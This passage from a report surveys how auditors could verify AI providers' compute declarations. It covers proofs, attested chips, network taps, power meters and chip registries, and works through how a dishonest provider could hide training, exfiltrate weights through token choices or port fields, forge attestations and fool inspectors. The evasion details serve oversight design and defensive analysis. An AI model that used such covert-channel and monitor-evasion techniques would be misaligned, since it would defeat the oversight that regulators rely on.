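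For reinforcement learning, the provider would have to commit to the random seeds behind each piece of text the model generates for its own training, and prove that the model produced that text. If a second model scores the text, that model needs its own verified training record. The proposal recommends starting with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

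The design assumes that the auditor can watch every link between machines. When a training run is spread across several data centres, different companies or countries may own different parts of the network, so it is unclear who would control the monitoring. Records from those parts would also have to agree despite delays and mismatched clocks.

Even an honest provider could fail an audit because of faulty hardware. Chips sometimes make silent errors, which the proposal estimates at one per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The declared run uses about 27 million chip-hours, so it would contain roughly 270 to 2,700 errors. If each affected a different step, an auditor checking 1,000 full steps would select between 3 and 27 affected ones on average. When the provider repeated those steps, the results wouldn't match its own commitments. Failing a provider on its first mismatch would therefore fail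 most honest providers, but allowing a few mismatches would let a dishonest provider falsify some steps and still pass.

The proposal's title states that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible. The paper makes a reasonable case for building such a system for dense pre-training, but the system's hardest component is untested, and the leading models increasingly depend on methods it doesn't yet cover.

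### Chips outside the proof

Even if these proofs work, they cover only the committed record, as replay does, so they can't reveal a secret job the provider left out of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats checking declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones as separate goals.

The FLOP ceiling has the same limitation. After closing its record at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the provider could copy the final weights to other machines and train them for another 10^25 FLOP. The counter would not change, and every proof would remain valid. If the provider later released the longer-trained model, an auditor could find that its weights didn't match the committed ones, but this check would be impossible if the provider kept the model for internal use. Because the proof doesn't show which chips did the work, an auditor looking for the extra training would need evidence from the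 hardware.

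## Attested chips and network taps as independent witnesses

Replay and zero-knowledge proofs both rely on the provider's own records, which don't show how fast the chips worked. Suppose the provider declares 40 per cent utilisation for its run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP but achieves 60 per cent. It finishes each window of 100 training steps in about 65 minutes instead of 98, uses the other 33 minutes for a second job, and still posts the window's root on schedule. Over 68 days, the gaps leave room for about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the secret job in the earlier example.

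The provider could also file the records of a run it finished a year ago. The calculations are genuine, so replaying them would reveal no errors, but the chips did none of that work this quarter. Requiring the initial weights to depend on a fresh random value would prevent this, but it wouldn't reveal the 33-minute gaps.

To find those, the auditor needs evidence that the provider doesn't produce. It can come from the chips, if they sign statements about the software they run, or from devices that record the traffic on the data centre's cables. A power meter is less help, because even a tamper-proof one doesn't confirm that the declared work ran, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) acknowledges.

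### From a chip's key to a receipt

A chip maker can put a private key in each chip at the factory and sign a certificate for the matching public key. The chip can then produce an attestation, a signed statement about its hardware and software:

1. The auditor sends a fresh random number, which stops the provider from reusing an old statement.
2. The chip hashes the software it has loaded. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
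3. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with its private key.
4. The auditor checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the measurement with the hash of the software it approved.

If the provider changes one line of the approved software, the measurement changes and the check fails.

A compute declaration also has to cover what the program did after loading. Processors with confidential computing let a program add a short value of its own to the signed statement. A training program could write a workload receipt containing the job number, the number of training steps and the hashes of the weights before and after training, then add the receipt's hash to the statement. Anyone who has read the source code knows how the program filled in the receipt.

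A smart contract could check such a receipt without an oracle, because the only inputs it needs are the maker's public key, the approved measurements, the signature and the random number, which could come from a recent block. If checking the certificates on the ledger costs too much, a separate service can check them and post the result, but the contract then depends on that service as an oracle, even if the service itself runs on attested hardware.

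Current GPUs attest to less than this. An H100's own report covers the chip's identity, firmware and security settings. A second report, from the server's main processor, covers the software the customer loaded. Neither includes a count of the GPU's operations. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025) that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. The declared run used 16,384 chips in 2,048 eight-chip servers, so someone would also have to combine thousands of receipts into one total.

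Receipts could expose the second job if the approved program has exclusive use of the GPUs for the whole run. The provider would then have to close the program in every window to run other work, and each restart would need a new attestation. But a chip in ordinary mode produces no receipts, so the auditor can't tell whether it was idle or busy.

### What a guarantee processor would add

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor" between the chip and the outside world. This processor could read all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip, so the operation count wouldn't rely on the customer's program.

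For the declared run, each guarantee processor would sign a total of about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP for its chip. The processors could authenticate one another's messages, add the totals and sign a joint statement that the model took less than 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. Petrie and colleagues think flexHEGs could even show that nobody had ever trained a model above some threshold on a given set of devices, which replaying a declared run can't do. In the example above, the processors would count the second job's operations as well as the declared run's.

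If someone tried to open the enclosure, a sensor would trigger a response that erases the private key and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor could also enforce licences, but it can produce evidence without doing so.

This hardware is still years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates on-chip FLOP counting as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. The effect of a guarantee processor on the chip's speed is also unknown.

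The H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory accesses and network traffic, so a regulator could start using them much sooner than new hardware. However, engineers designed them for debugging, and the provider can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest operator. They may still be good enough to measure the utilisation of a provider that has no reason to lie.

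### When the provider owns the building

Attestation is trustworthy only if the chip's key stays secret. Cloud customers usually want protection from malicious software or a curious employee, but a compute auditor has to consider a provider that owns the machine and can spend months opening it and attaching instruments. Researchers have already compromised attestation keys through physical attacks on processors. A provider with a stolen key can sign a receipt for a program that never ran, and the contract will accept it. The chip's maker can revoke the key, but only after someone discovers the theft.

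The auditor can limit the damage from extracted keys by tying each key to one chip in a known place and rejecting receipts for more work than that chip could have done. To forge receipts for 10 per cent of its servers, the provider would then have to extract keys from about 205 of them. If the auditor accepts any genuine key, a single extracted key may be enough to forge the same receipts.

The chip's maker also has to be trustworthy. Naci Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that rival states will believe a commercial vendor can resist pressure from foreign governments or its own. A factory can build in a fault that inspectors will struggle to find. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip without adding any circuits, by changing how its silicon was chemically treated. The change was almost invisible under an electron microscope.

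Ansari argues for a lower standard, in which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections. That seems realistic for a national regulator that can seal server racks, visit unannounced and fine a company that breaks a seal. Under a treaty, however, inspectors from one country would have to rely on seals, chips and keys that the other country's best engineers had years to study.

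### Hashing the traffic at the boundary

A secret training job is of limited use to the provider if the result can't leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) therefore proposes putting a "Secure Gateway Device" on every link between the data centre and the outside world to hash everything that enters or leaves. The auditor stores the hashes, the provider stores the data, and the auditor can later ask to have any part of the data checked.

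The device would sit just inside the point where the data centre removes internet encryption, so that it captures readable traffic. Even if the traffic is hashed, a sender can hide messages in details that the hashes don't cover. For example, choosing port number 5000 or 5001 for a connection transmits one bit. At 1,000 connections per second, this adds up to about 10 megabytes a day.

A component called an active warden overwrites port numbers and similar fields with random values so that senders cannot hide messages in them. To prevent either side from controlling these values, each side commits to a number before either number is revealed. The warden then combines the two numbers, writing 1 where their bits differ and 0 where they match, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100. The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most signals hidden in their timing.

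The contents then go to a hash processor that the auditor trusts. This processor handles customers' conversations in readable form, so the provider has good reason to worry about leaks. The processor can send its hashes out only through one optical fibre, and a passive splitter on that fibre gives the provider a copy of the light. The provider compares this copy with hashes it recomputes from its own data, to confirm that nothing else is leaving. The provider also controls a relay that evens out the timing of the hashes, and a second splitter lets the auditor's equipment check that the relay hasn't changed them. Each side needs to trust only its own processors and the splitters, which are made of fused glass and can be inspected by both.

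Cankaya and colleagues had tested the design only in a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. They assume that each GPU serving a model produces 2,000 tokens per second and that each token leaves in a 200-byte message. At that rate, the provider's 16,384 chips would send out about 52 gigabits per second, over a thousand times what the simulation handled. Faster hardware could probably close this gap, since a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash roughly 410 gigabits per second, and researchers have built wardens that run at 100 gigabits per second. Nobody has yet combined the parts and had a determined attacker try to defeat the combined system.

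### What the taps would cost

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts adding comparatively little. For a full deployment, they estimate that a provider with 100,000 GPUs serving customers at full capacity for a year would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data. That would take 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At about €500 per drive, the total would be €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

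On the same assumptions, the provider in the running example would store about 51 petabytes per quarter, on drives costing roughly €910,000. Servers, backups, guards and the checking facility would add to this cost. But the estimate assumes a wasteful format in which each 200-byte message carries a single token, and simple compression would considerably reduce the storage needed.

The auditor's storage needs depend on how much data goes into each hash. Storing one hash per token would take about 8 petabytes for the quarter. It would also let an auditor uncover the provider's data by guessing each token from only about 200,000 possibilities. The provider can't easily prevent this by adding a secret random value, because the auditor's device does the hashing. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing 100 packets together. With 100 packets per hash,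 guessing becomes infeasible and the hashes fit on three drives.

### A checking facility with two sets of computers

When the auditor picks a hash, something has to examine the customer data behind it without disclosing that data. Shavit's trusted cluster would do this with chips that both sides have checked. The design in Cankaya's system overview avoids shared chips by placing two sets of computers, one trusted by each side, in an isolated room inside the provider's facility.

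The auditor's challenge enters through a one-way link. The provider supplies the matching data and everything needed to repeat the calculation, such as the model, its settings and the random seed. Each side's computer checks the data against the hash, repeats the calculation and determines whether the rules allowed it. If both computers reach the same result, a verdict leaves the room, and both sides see exactly what was sent.

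Repeating the calculation requires AI chips, which are too complicated for either side to trust fully. Cankaya would have a small, simple computer send the inputs to an AI chip but withhold the provider's claimed answer, so that a corrupted chip couldn't copy it.

If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the provider fails. If the calculation gives a different answer, the two sides investigate, since the cause could be a lie or a technical fault. They also investigate if the two computers disagree, and in that case no verdict is released. The auditor can exploit this last rule by having its computer read the secret data and deliberately report a different result, which leaks one bit to the auditor each time. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

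If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

### How much can leave inside ordinary answers

A customer's chatbot answer can carry a hidden message even when the gateway hashes every byte. A language model chooses each token partly at random, and a provider that controls the choice can use it to encode data. A free choice from a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens carries about 17 bits. If the declared model could plausibly have produced only two tokens, each equally likely, the choice carries one bit, and if it could have produced only one, the choice carries none.

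*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, an ICML 2026 paper, proposes an audit in which all traffic passes through a device that records commitments to it in encrypted form. The auditor selects an output at random, and the provider has to show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A secret job could have sent out no more information than the calculation fails to predict. The provider could do the recomputation inside an enclosure controlled by the auditor, the auditor could do it inside one controlled by the provider, or a zero-knowledge proof could replace either arrangement.

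The ICML proposal describes a planned prototype but reports no test results. The closest measurement is in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for catching an intruder who smuggles a model's weights out through its answers. The method relies on a model's output being nearly deterministic once the checker knows the random seed. On a model with 30 billion weights, it cut the amount of data an intruder could hide in the answers to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. Cankaya and colleagues convert this to about 0.1 bits per token.

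That is a large reduction, but 16,384 chips produce so many tokens that at full capacity they could still leak about 3.3 megabits per second. At that rate, smuggling out the declared run's 810 gigabytes of weights would take about 23 days, compared with three hours if nobody checked the tokens. The declared run and the secret job together leave about 13 days of the quarter free, which is too short for the full copy but long enough for one rounded to 8 bits per weight, which would take about 11 days. This is a worst case, with every chip serving customers and the provider manipulating every answer.

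The 0.1-bit figure also comes from an easier setting, in which Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks unrestricted physical access to the hardware and rule out side channels such as timing. A cloud provider has that physical access, so the limit holds only if the gateway and the guards enforce these assumptions.

Better reproducibility could bring the leak closer to zero, since most of what remains comes from checkers tolerating small rounding differences between chips. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that a software simulation of the GPU can predict and reproduce these differences. For this to work, the provider would have to log details such as which requests the chips processed together.

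Small secrets can get out even when leakage is limited. A provider can fake a hardware failure and encode about 13 bits by choosing where an answer breaks off. At normal failure rates, a cluster of this size could send around 100 bits a day, so a page of 3,000 characters would take about eight months. At 3.3 megabits per second, the same page would take less than a hundredth of a second. A limit on leakage therefore makes it much harder to steal a model than to steal a short description of a better training method.

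The method also works better for checking a model's answers than for checking training results. When a training run finishes, the provider legitimately sends out 810 gigabytes of weights, which look like random numbers. If the auditor tolerates differences in the last bit of each weight, the provider can hide 405 billion bits, or about 51 gigabytes, in a single copy.

### Traffic between the servers

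A gateway at the boundary wouldn't detect the second job in the 33-minute gaps until the job's result left the building, and Cankaya and colleagues say that such a gateway doesn't directly prevent covert work. Taps between the servers could detect the job while it ran. During training, servers constantly exchange the weight updates they have calculated, and this traffic would look different while the chips worked on another model.

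H100 clusters commonly give each chip a 400-gigabit-per-second link, so the 16,384 links inside the cluster could carry up to 6.6 petabits per second, over 100,000 times the traffic at the boundary. Cankaya expects that auditors would have to sample this traffic at random. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved problems, such as whether the light is still strong enough after a splitter divides it.

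Each server's network card could instead hash its own traffic and sign the result, as an attested chip does. The cards are already connected to the right cables, so this needs no optical splitters. Petrie and colleagues reported in 2025 that Amazon was working on custom network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers, and a card that handles every packet could in principle hash them as well. But the provider could attack the card's key, as it could with any other chip in its building. Amazon would also have designed the card, so an auditor would be relying on the company it was auditing. For a treaty, a tap that the auditor built and guards seems clearly better. Attested cards make more sense for a national regulator that wants wide coverage at low cost and can test a few of them against its own taps.

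Neither method covers traffic between chips inside one server, which runs over separate connections. This matters little for H100s, because a server's eight chips at 40 per cent utilisation can perform about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP in a quarter, well below the limit of 10^23 in the provider's declaration. Newer systems connect 72 chips in this way, and even at an H100's speed such a group could perform 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP in a quarter, which is above the limit.

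| Evidence | What it covers | What it misses | Readiness | Who has to trust what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by current chips | The chip's identity, firmware and loaded software | Operations performed; work in ordinary mode | In use, but not for compute audits | The auditor trusts the maker and the secrecy of the key |
| Guarantee processors | Data entering and leaving each chip; FLOP totals | Chips without one | No working prototype | Both sides trust the design, the factory and the enclosure |
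| Auditor's taps at the boundary | All traffic on the tapped links | Traffic between and inside servers; hidden radio links | Simulated; most parts exist | Each side trusts its own processors; both trust the splitters and the guards |
| Auditor's taps between servers | Exchanges between servers during training | Traffic inside a server | Unsolved optical problems | The same as at the boundary |
| Attested network cards | Traffic through each card | Traffic inside a server; cards the provider adds | Encrypting cards in development in 2025 | The auditor trusts the card's maker and the secrecy of its key |

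The gateway is useful only if data has no other way out, so the guards in the table have a demanding job. A technician could carry out 34 copies of the model on one 28-terabyte drive. Cankaya would have inspectors watch the perimeter, check the devices that staff carry in and out, and install sensors for suspicious radio or sound signals.

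## Accounting for every chip the provider controls

To test the provider's claim that no other run on its chips exceeded 10^23 FLOP, the auditor has to calculate the total compute the chips could have performed in the quarter, subtract the uses that have passed verification, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden run. Researchers call this compute accounting.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes work hidden on chips the auditor knows about from work on chips the auditor doesn't know about. A provider needs only one of these to cheat, so careful accounting at the declared site achieves little if the provider can keep an undeclared cluster elsewhere.

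### How much work could fit in the quarter

At 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 16,384 H100s could perform 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but real workloads never run at the peak for long. At 40 per cent utilisation, the fleet's capacity for the quarter is

16,384 × 7.776 × 10^6 s × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 5.04 × 10^25 FLOP

The declared run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes up 75 per cent of this. The remaining 1.24 × 10^25 is enough for an undeclared run above 10^25, the EU's threshold. To rule one out, the auditor has to account for just over 80 per cent of the chip time, which means verifying more than four days of other work on top of the declared run's 68. Ruling out smaller runs takes a much fuller account:

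| Undeclared run to rule out | Share of chip time to account for | Fleet time that can stay unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 80.2 per cent | 17.9 days |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP (the secret job) | 90.1 per cent | 8.9 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (the provider's claim) | 99.8 per cent | 4.3 hours |

None of the measurements described below comes close to the precision in the last row, so an auditor using these methods can't confirm a provider's claim at that precision.

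The result also depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 50 per cent, the fleet's capacity rises to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the remainder doubles to 2.5 × 10^25, because the declared run would have finished in 54 days and left 36 free. If network taps confirm that the run took 68 days, the fleet could still perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the remaining 22 days at 50 per cent utilisation. An auditor should assume the utilisation that a skilled provider could reach, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that training runs commonly achieve about 50 per cent.

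The peak rate needs the same care. The 9.89 × 10^14 figure is for dense arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, where "dense" means the chip performs every multiplication. Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 is twice as high because it assumes the chip can skip half of them. The higher figure, 1.98 × 10^15, also applies to dense 8-bit arithmetic, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses it to estimate what running a model costs. With that rate in the formula, the remainder would be 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, five times as large. The choice of rate matters even if nobody misreads the data sheet, because a hidden run could use 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek largely did to train its V3 model, and fit about twice as many operations into the free time.

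### Three ways to compare total and declared use

Auditors can't directly read a chip's rate of computation from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes three workarounds, which all assume that replay or a similar check has already confirmed the declared operations.

Option A counts chip-hours. Electricity meters on each server show when its chips were active, and the auditor works out how many of those hours the declared run needed:

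chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

The auditor assumes a high utilisation so that a provider can't gain hidden time by working faster than it admits. At 50 per cent, the declared run accounts for 21.3 million chip-hours. But an honest provider that managed only 40 per cent would have used 26.7 million, and the extra 5.3 million chip-hours would look suspicious because they could be enough for a run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The paper suggests basing the assumption on what similar clusters have achieved, and helping slower providers to speed up, perhaps with compensation.

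Option B estimates how many operations the hardware executed and compares that with the declared total. Recomputation complicates the comparison because it can add 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to the declared run's hardware total. The rules could cap recomputation or ban it, though a ban would make training considerably less efficient. Option B suits inference better than training, because inference doesn't normally involve recomputation.

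In Option C, the auditor looks for a physical signature, such as a pattern of power use or network traffic over time. The auditor runs the declared job on a small trusted cluster, records its pattern, and counts only the chip-hours at the data centre that match. A provider might be able to finish the job in fewer hours while imitating its pattern, which the paper lists as an open problem. Options A and C work well together, since a trick that raised utilisation above the auditor's assumption might also change the signature.

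Option A seems the best starting point for a regulator, because providers already bill by the chip-hour and the main uncertainty is a single number that engineers can debate. But at 40 per cent utilisation, the declared run accounts for only 75 per cent of the quarter, so the auditor still has to find out what happened in the other 22 days.

### When the remaining chips served customers

Suppose the provider says its chips spent those 22 days, or about 8.7 million chip-hours, running chatbots for customers. The auditor can rerun a random sample of the recorded questions on the declared model and compare the answers.

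For some mixture-of-experts models, the auditor has to rerun the whole batch of questions that the chips processed together, because the model sends part of a question to a different expert when the best one is at capacity with other customers' questions.

Somebody also has to store customers' questions, which conflicts with the "zero data retention" option that some AI companies offer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storage would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of inference, so the obstacle is privacy. The provider could delete the data after a few days, or large customers could keep their own logs and produce them on request. The paper also considers exempting small customers from storage and relying on their own reports of what they ran. But a small customer might not notice if a smaller model answered its questions, and the provider could use the computing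 time saved for something else.

Matching answers still don't show how long the chips took to produce them. Inference often runs at low utilisation because customers want quick replies, and the paper says utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent across workloads. If the provider declares 5 per cent for its 22 days of chatbot work but achieves 30 per cent by processing more questions at once, it finishes in under four days. It could then use the other 18 days for a training run of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. The auditor could check for this by measuring how quickly customers received their replies, since larger batches usually slow each reply.

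A provider can also overstate how much computation its chips performed. It might submit the same work several times, declare code that includes calculations the chips never ran, or choose questions whose answers it can predict with little computation. Auditors can search for duplicates and ask for the intermediate results of each calculation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes unused calculations as the hardest of these to catch, because someone has to inspect the code and recognise that they serve no purpose.

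Scientific computing raises similar problems. An auditor can re-run part of a physics simulation from a saved state, and can check the output of cryptocurrency mining almost instantly. Where no such check exists, the provider could move the work to ordinary processors, which don't count towards the total.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to avoid much of this checking. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry chatbot answers but not the constant exchange of weight updates that large training runs need. A group of 128 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation can perform about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP in a quarter, far below 10^25. An auditor could then inspect the cables instead of customers' questions. This works only for chips the provider sets aside for inference, and the chips in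 the running example also had to train a model together for 68 days.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply should limit how much hidden work is possible. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* tests how tight that limit is when the provider is trying to cheat. Its model for a chip's power at time t is

P(t) = r(t) × F(t) + P_0(t)

Here F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P_0 is the overhead power the chip draws without computing anything. The auditor sees only P. The provider controls r, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the supply voltage, where the chip fetches its data, and which numbers it multiplies. Multiplying zeros takes little energy because few transistors switch.

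The paper assumes that nobody can falsify the meter, that the declared work really ran, and that the auditor has confirmed its number format. On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). For 100 declared operations, the auditor has to accept a reading of up to 219 picojoules, since an honest run might need that much. A cheating provider can do the declared work with 110 picojoules and use the other 109 for hidden 8-bit operations, which use as little as 0.51 picojoules each. It could run about 214 of them without exceeding the accepted reading.

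Hidden work also needs time on the chip. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's peak capacity, the most that can stay hidden, as a share of that capacity, is the smaller of two limits:

β(h) = min[ h(r_high − r_low)/r_hidden + ΔP_0/(r_hidden × F_max), (1 − h)γ ]

The energy limit comes first. In it, ΔP_0 is the uncertainty in the overhead, about 41 watts on the A100. F_max is the chip's peak rate in the declared format, and γ is how much faster the hidden format runs, which is 2 for 8-bit against 16-bit work. More declared work makes it easier to hide extra energy use but leaves less time for hidden work. The worst case is h = 0.42, where hidden work running at double speed in the remaining 58 per cent of the time gives β = 1.16.

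A bound of 1.16 means that the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's full capacity in its declared format. This is a worst case that perhaps no real schedule can reach, because it assumes that declared work, hidden work and overhead all use as little energy as possible at the same time. The researchers therefore also built an attack, in which an honest run and a cheating run did the same number of declared operations in a 10-second window and used matching amounts of energy, but the cheating run hid work equal to as much as 41 per cent of capacity. The true limit therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

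Extra checks lower the bound, and each row of the table includes the checks from the rows above it. The last column multiplies the bound by the running example's peak capacity of 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP. This column is only an illustration, because the measurements come from individual A100s and the paper offers no version for a whole fleet.

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Bound | Hidden work in the running example |
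|---|---|---|
| The meter reading and the declared number format | 1.16 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as a realistic piece of a language model | 0.071 | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| The chip was warm and loaded throughout, never cold | 0.059 | 7.4 × 10^24 |

Re-running the declared work helps only if the auditor knows the chip's clock speed at the time, because voltage, and with it the energy per operation, changes with the clock. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. No auditor can yet take a trustworthy clock reading, although an antenna beside the rack might eventually make this possible. The third row is an assumption about the cheater. The researchers measured two versions of a layer from Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, and found that useful operations used about five times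 as much energy as multiplying zeros. They don't claim that all useful work uses this much energy.

The auditor could instead assume that hidden training uses 16-bit arithmetic. This lowers the first row to 0.66 and the second to 0.23, which still leaves 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP in the running example. According to the paper, 16-bit training is highly likely, but assuming it is risky because DeepSeek has trained in 8-bit.

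Total energy is therefore weak evidence about busy chips. Only the last two rows fall below 10^25 FLOP, and the secret job would still fit within both. A real installation would probably do worse, because the researchers used the chip's own energy counter, while a meter on the power supply would also pick up cooling and conversion losses. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

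The same formula gives a more useful answer for idle chips, because a trusted meter can largely confirm a provider's claim that its chips were idle. With no declared work to disguise hidden operations, the provider can exploit only the uncertainty in the overhead. That uncertainty could conceal operations at 26 per cent of peak capacity if they multiply zeros, but only about 5 per cent if they use as much energy per operation as the Pythia layer. Over the 22 free days, 5 per cent would be about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP across the fleet.

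### Chips that are missing from the list

This accounting starts from the provider's list of 16,384 chips. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. A compute auditor who checks only the listed chips could similarly miss chips the provider left off the list.

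A hidden cluster doesn't have to be very big. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 3,250 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and about 800 can do it in a year. At $30,000 each, the 3,250 chips would cost just under $100 million. They would also be hard to notice in the wider market, since they are only about 0.2 per cent of the 1.5 to 2 million H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024.

The provider can also split a run between the two hiding places, with 6 × 10^24 FLOP in the unexplained time of its declared chips and the same amount on a hidden cluster. Each part is below 10^25 FLOP, but the total is above it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests halving the limit for each hiding place, so the auditor would have to account for 90 per cent of the declared chips' time instead of 80.

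To find chips that a provider has left out of its declaration, the auditor needs a list from somebody else. A registry could record each chip's serial number at the factory and add an entry whenever the chip changes owner, moves or is retired. If the registry shows that the provider bought 19,600 H100s and the declaration lists 16,384, the provider has to explain the other 3,216. Chips sold before the registry existed are harder to account for, because someone has to trace them after the sale.

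Sales records can fill in part of this history. Auditors could take a random sample of chips and follow each through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents and hide behind complicated ownership. Nvidia's chips also pass through a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world, so following them all would be impractical.

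A ledger is a reasonable place for the registry if rival companies or states have to share it. A smart contract can reject an entry that would give a chip's serial number two owners or place the chip at two sites on the same day. This would stop two providers from claiming the same chip, but it wouldn't show which of them had it.

### Why a serial number doesn't show where a chip is

In the Super Micro case mentioned earlier, replica servers allegedly stood in for real ones already in China, which shows how a correct registry entry can mislead an inspector. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

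Suppose the registry for those servers had been on a ledger. The entry would have shown the correct serial number, authorised site and delivery date, and nobody could have altered it. But anyone can print a serial number and stick it on an empty box, so an inspector who compared the sticker with the entry would have found a match while the chips were in another country.

Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identities of the company's representatives against names submitted in advance, examine the labels for tampering, and test whether the machines work. A better check is to switch on a sample of the chips and request an attestation from each. The inspector should first disconnect the server from the network. Otherwise, a replica could forward the request to the real chip abroad and return its signature.

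Video inspections cost less than in-person visits but give the provider more ways to deceive the auditor, including AI-generated footage. The auditor can ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack, which makes a prepared recording useless. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective and in-person visits as highly effective, though their example shows that a visit can fail if the inspector only reads labels.

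### Testing location from a distance

A chip can also provide evidence of its location by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends it a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply four milliseconds after sending the number, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away.

Avellar and Grunewald report an estimate that the necessary firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the technology. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported advanced chips.

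The method can't locate chips in a warehouse, because they can't reply. An owner can also slow the replies so that they reveal little about a chip's location, and a very fast private connection can make a chip seem closer than it is. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the chip's key the main security problem, because a device at the authorised site could then answer in the chip's place.

Random return requests do not require trusting the network. The regulator would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. Avellar and Grunewald also rate this proposal as highly effective. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at about 0.45 per cent a year in one group of 1,056 A100s and H100s. Embassy staff would have to recognise fakes and chips with swapped serial numbers.

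Small samples work well when the regulator suspects a particular owner. If a provider has sent 3,250 of its 16,384 registered chips elsewhere, a sample of 20 has about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If the regulator doesn't know which owner to suspect and samples from all the H100s sold in a year, it needs to request about 1,500 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the same 3,250. In both cases, the regulator can only request chips that are in the registry.

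### Runs spread over small sites

A provider could spread its hidden chips across many buildings. Scher and Thiergart warn that improvements in distributed training could let several data centres with around 5,000 chips each carry out one large training run together. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, and that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret buildings. If a rule exempted sites with fewer than 500 chips, seven such sites could hold the 3,250 H100s needed to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a quarter.

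Satellite images help find large new data centres, but they are much less useful for finding a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building. Unusual purchases of cooling or electrical equipment might reveal a site, and so might its staff. Meta's paper on Llama 3, the model family on which the running example is based, lists 529 contributors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes sending many employees on routine private visits to an office that the auditor controls, so that the provider can't tell which of them reported something. The auditor could also offer rewards for reports that turn out to be true.

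Information from staff can expose a cluster that isn't in any chip registry. It is available now, whereas most of the technical methods need years of work. But a hidden run may need far fewer people than a public product, and the provider can choose those it trusts most. That group will probably shrink further as AI systems take over more of the engineering, although somebody still has to install the chips, maintain them and pay for the electricity.

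## Reporting the verdict to a smart contract and setting the penalty

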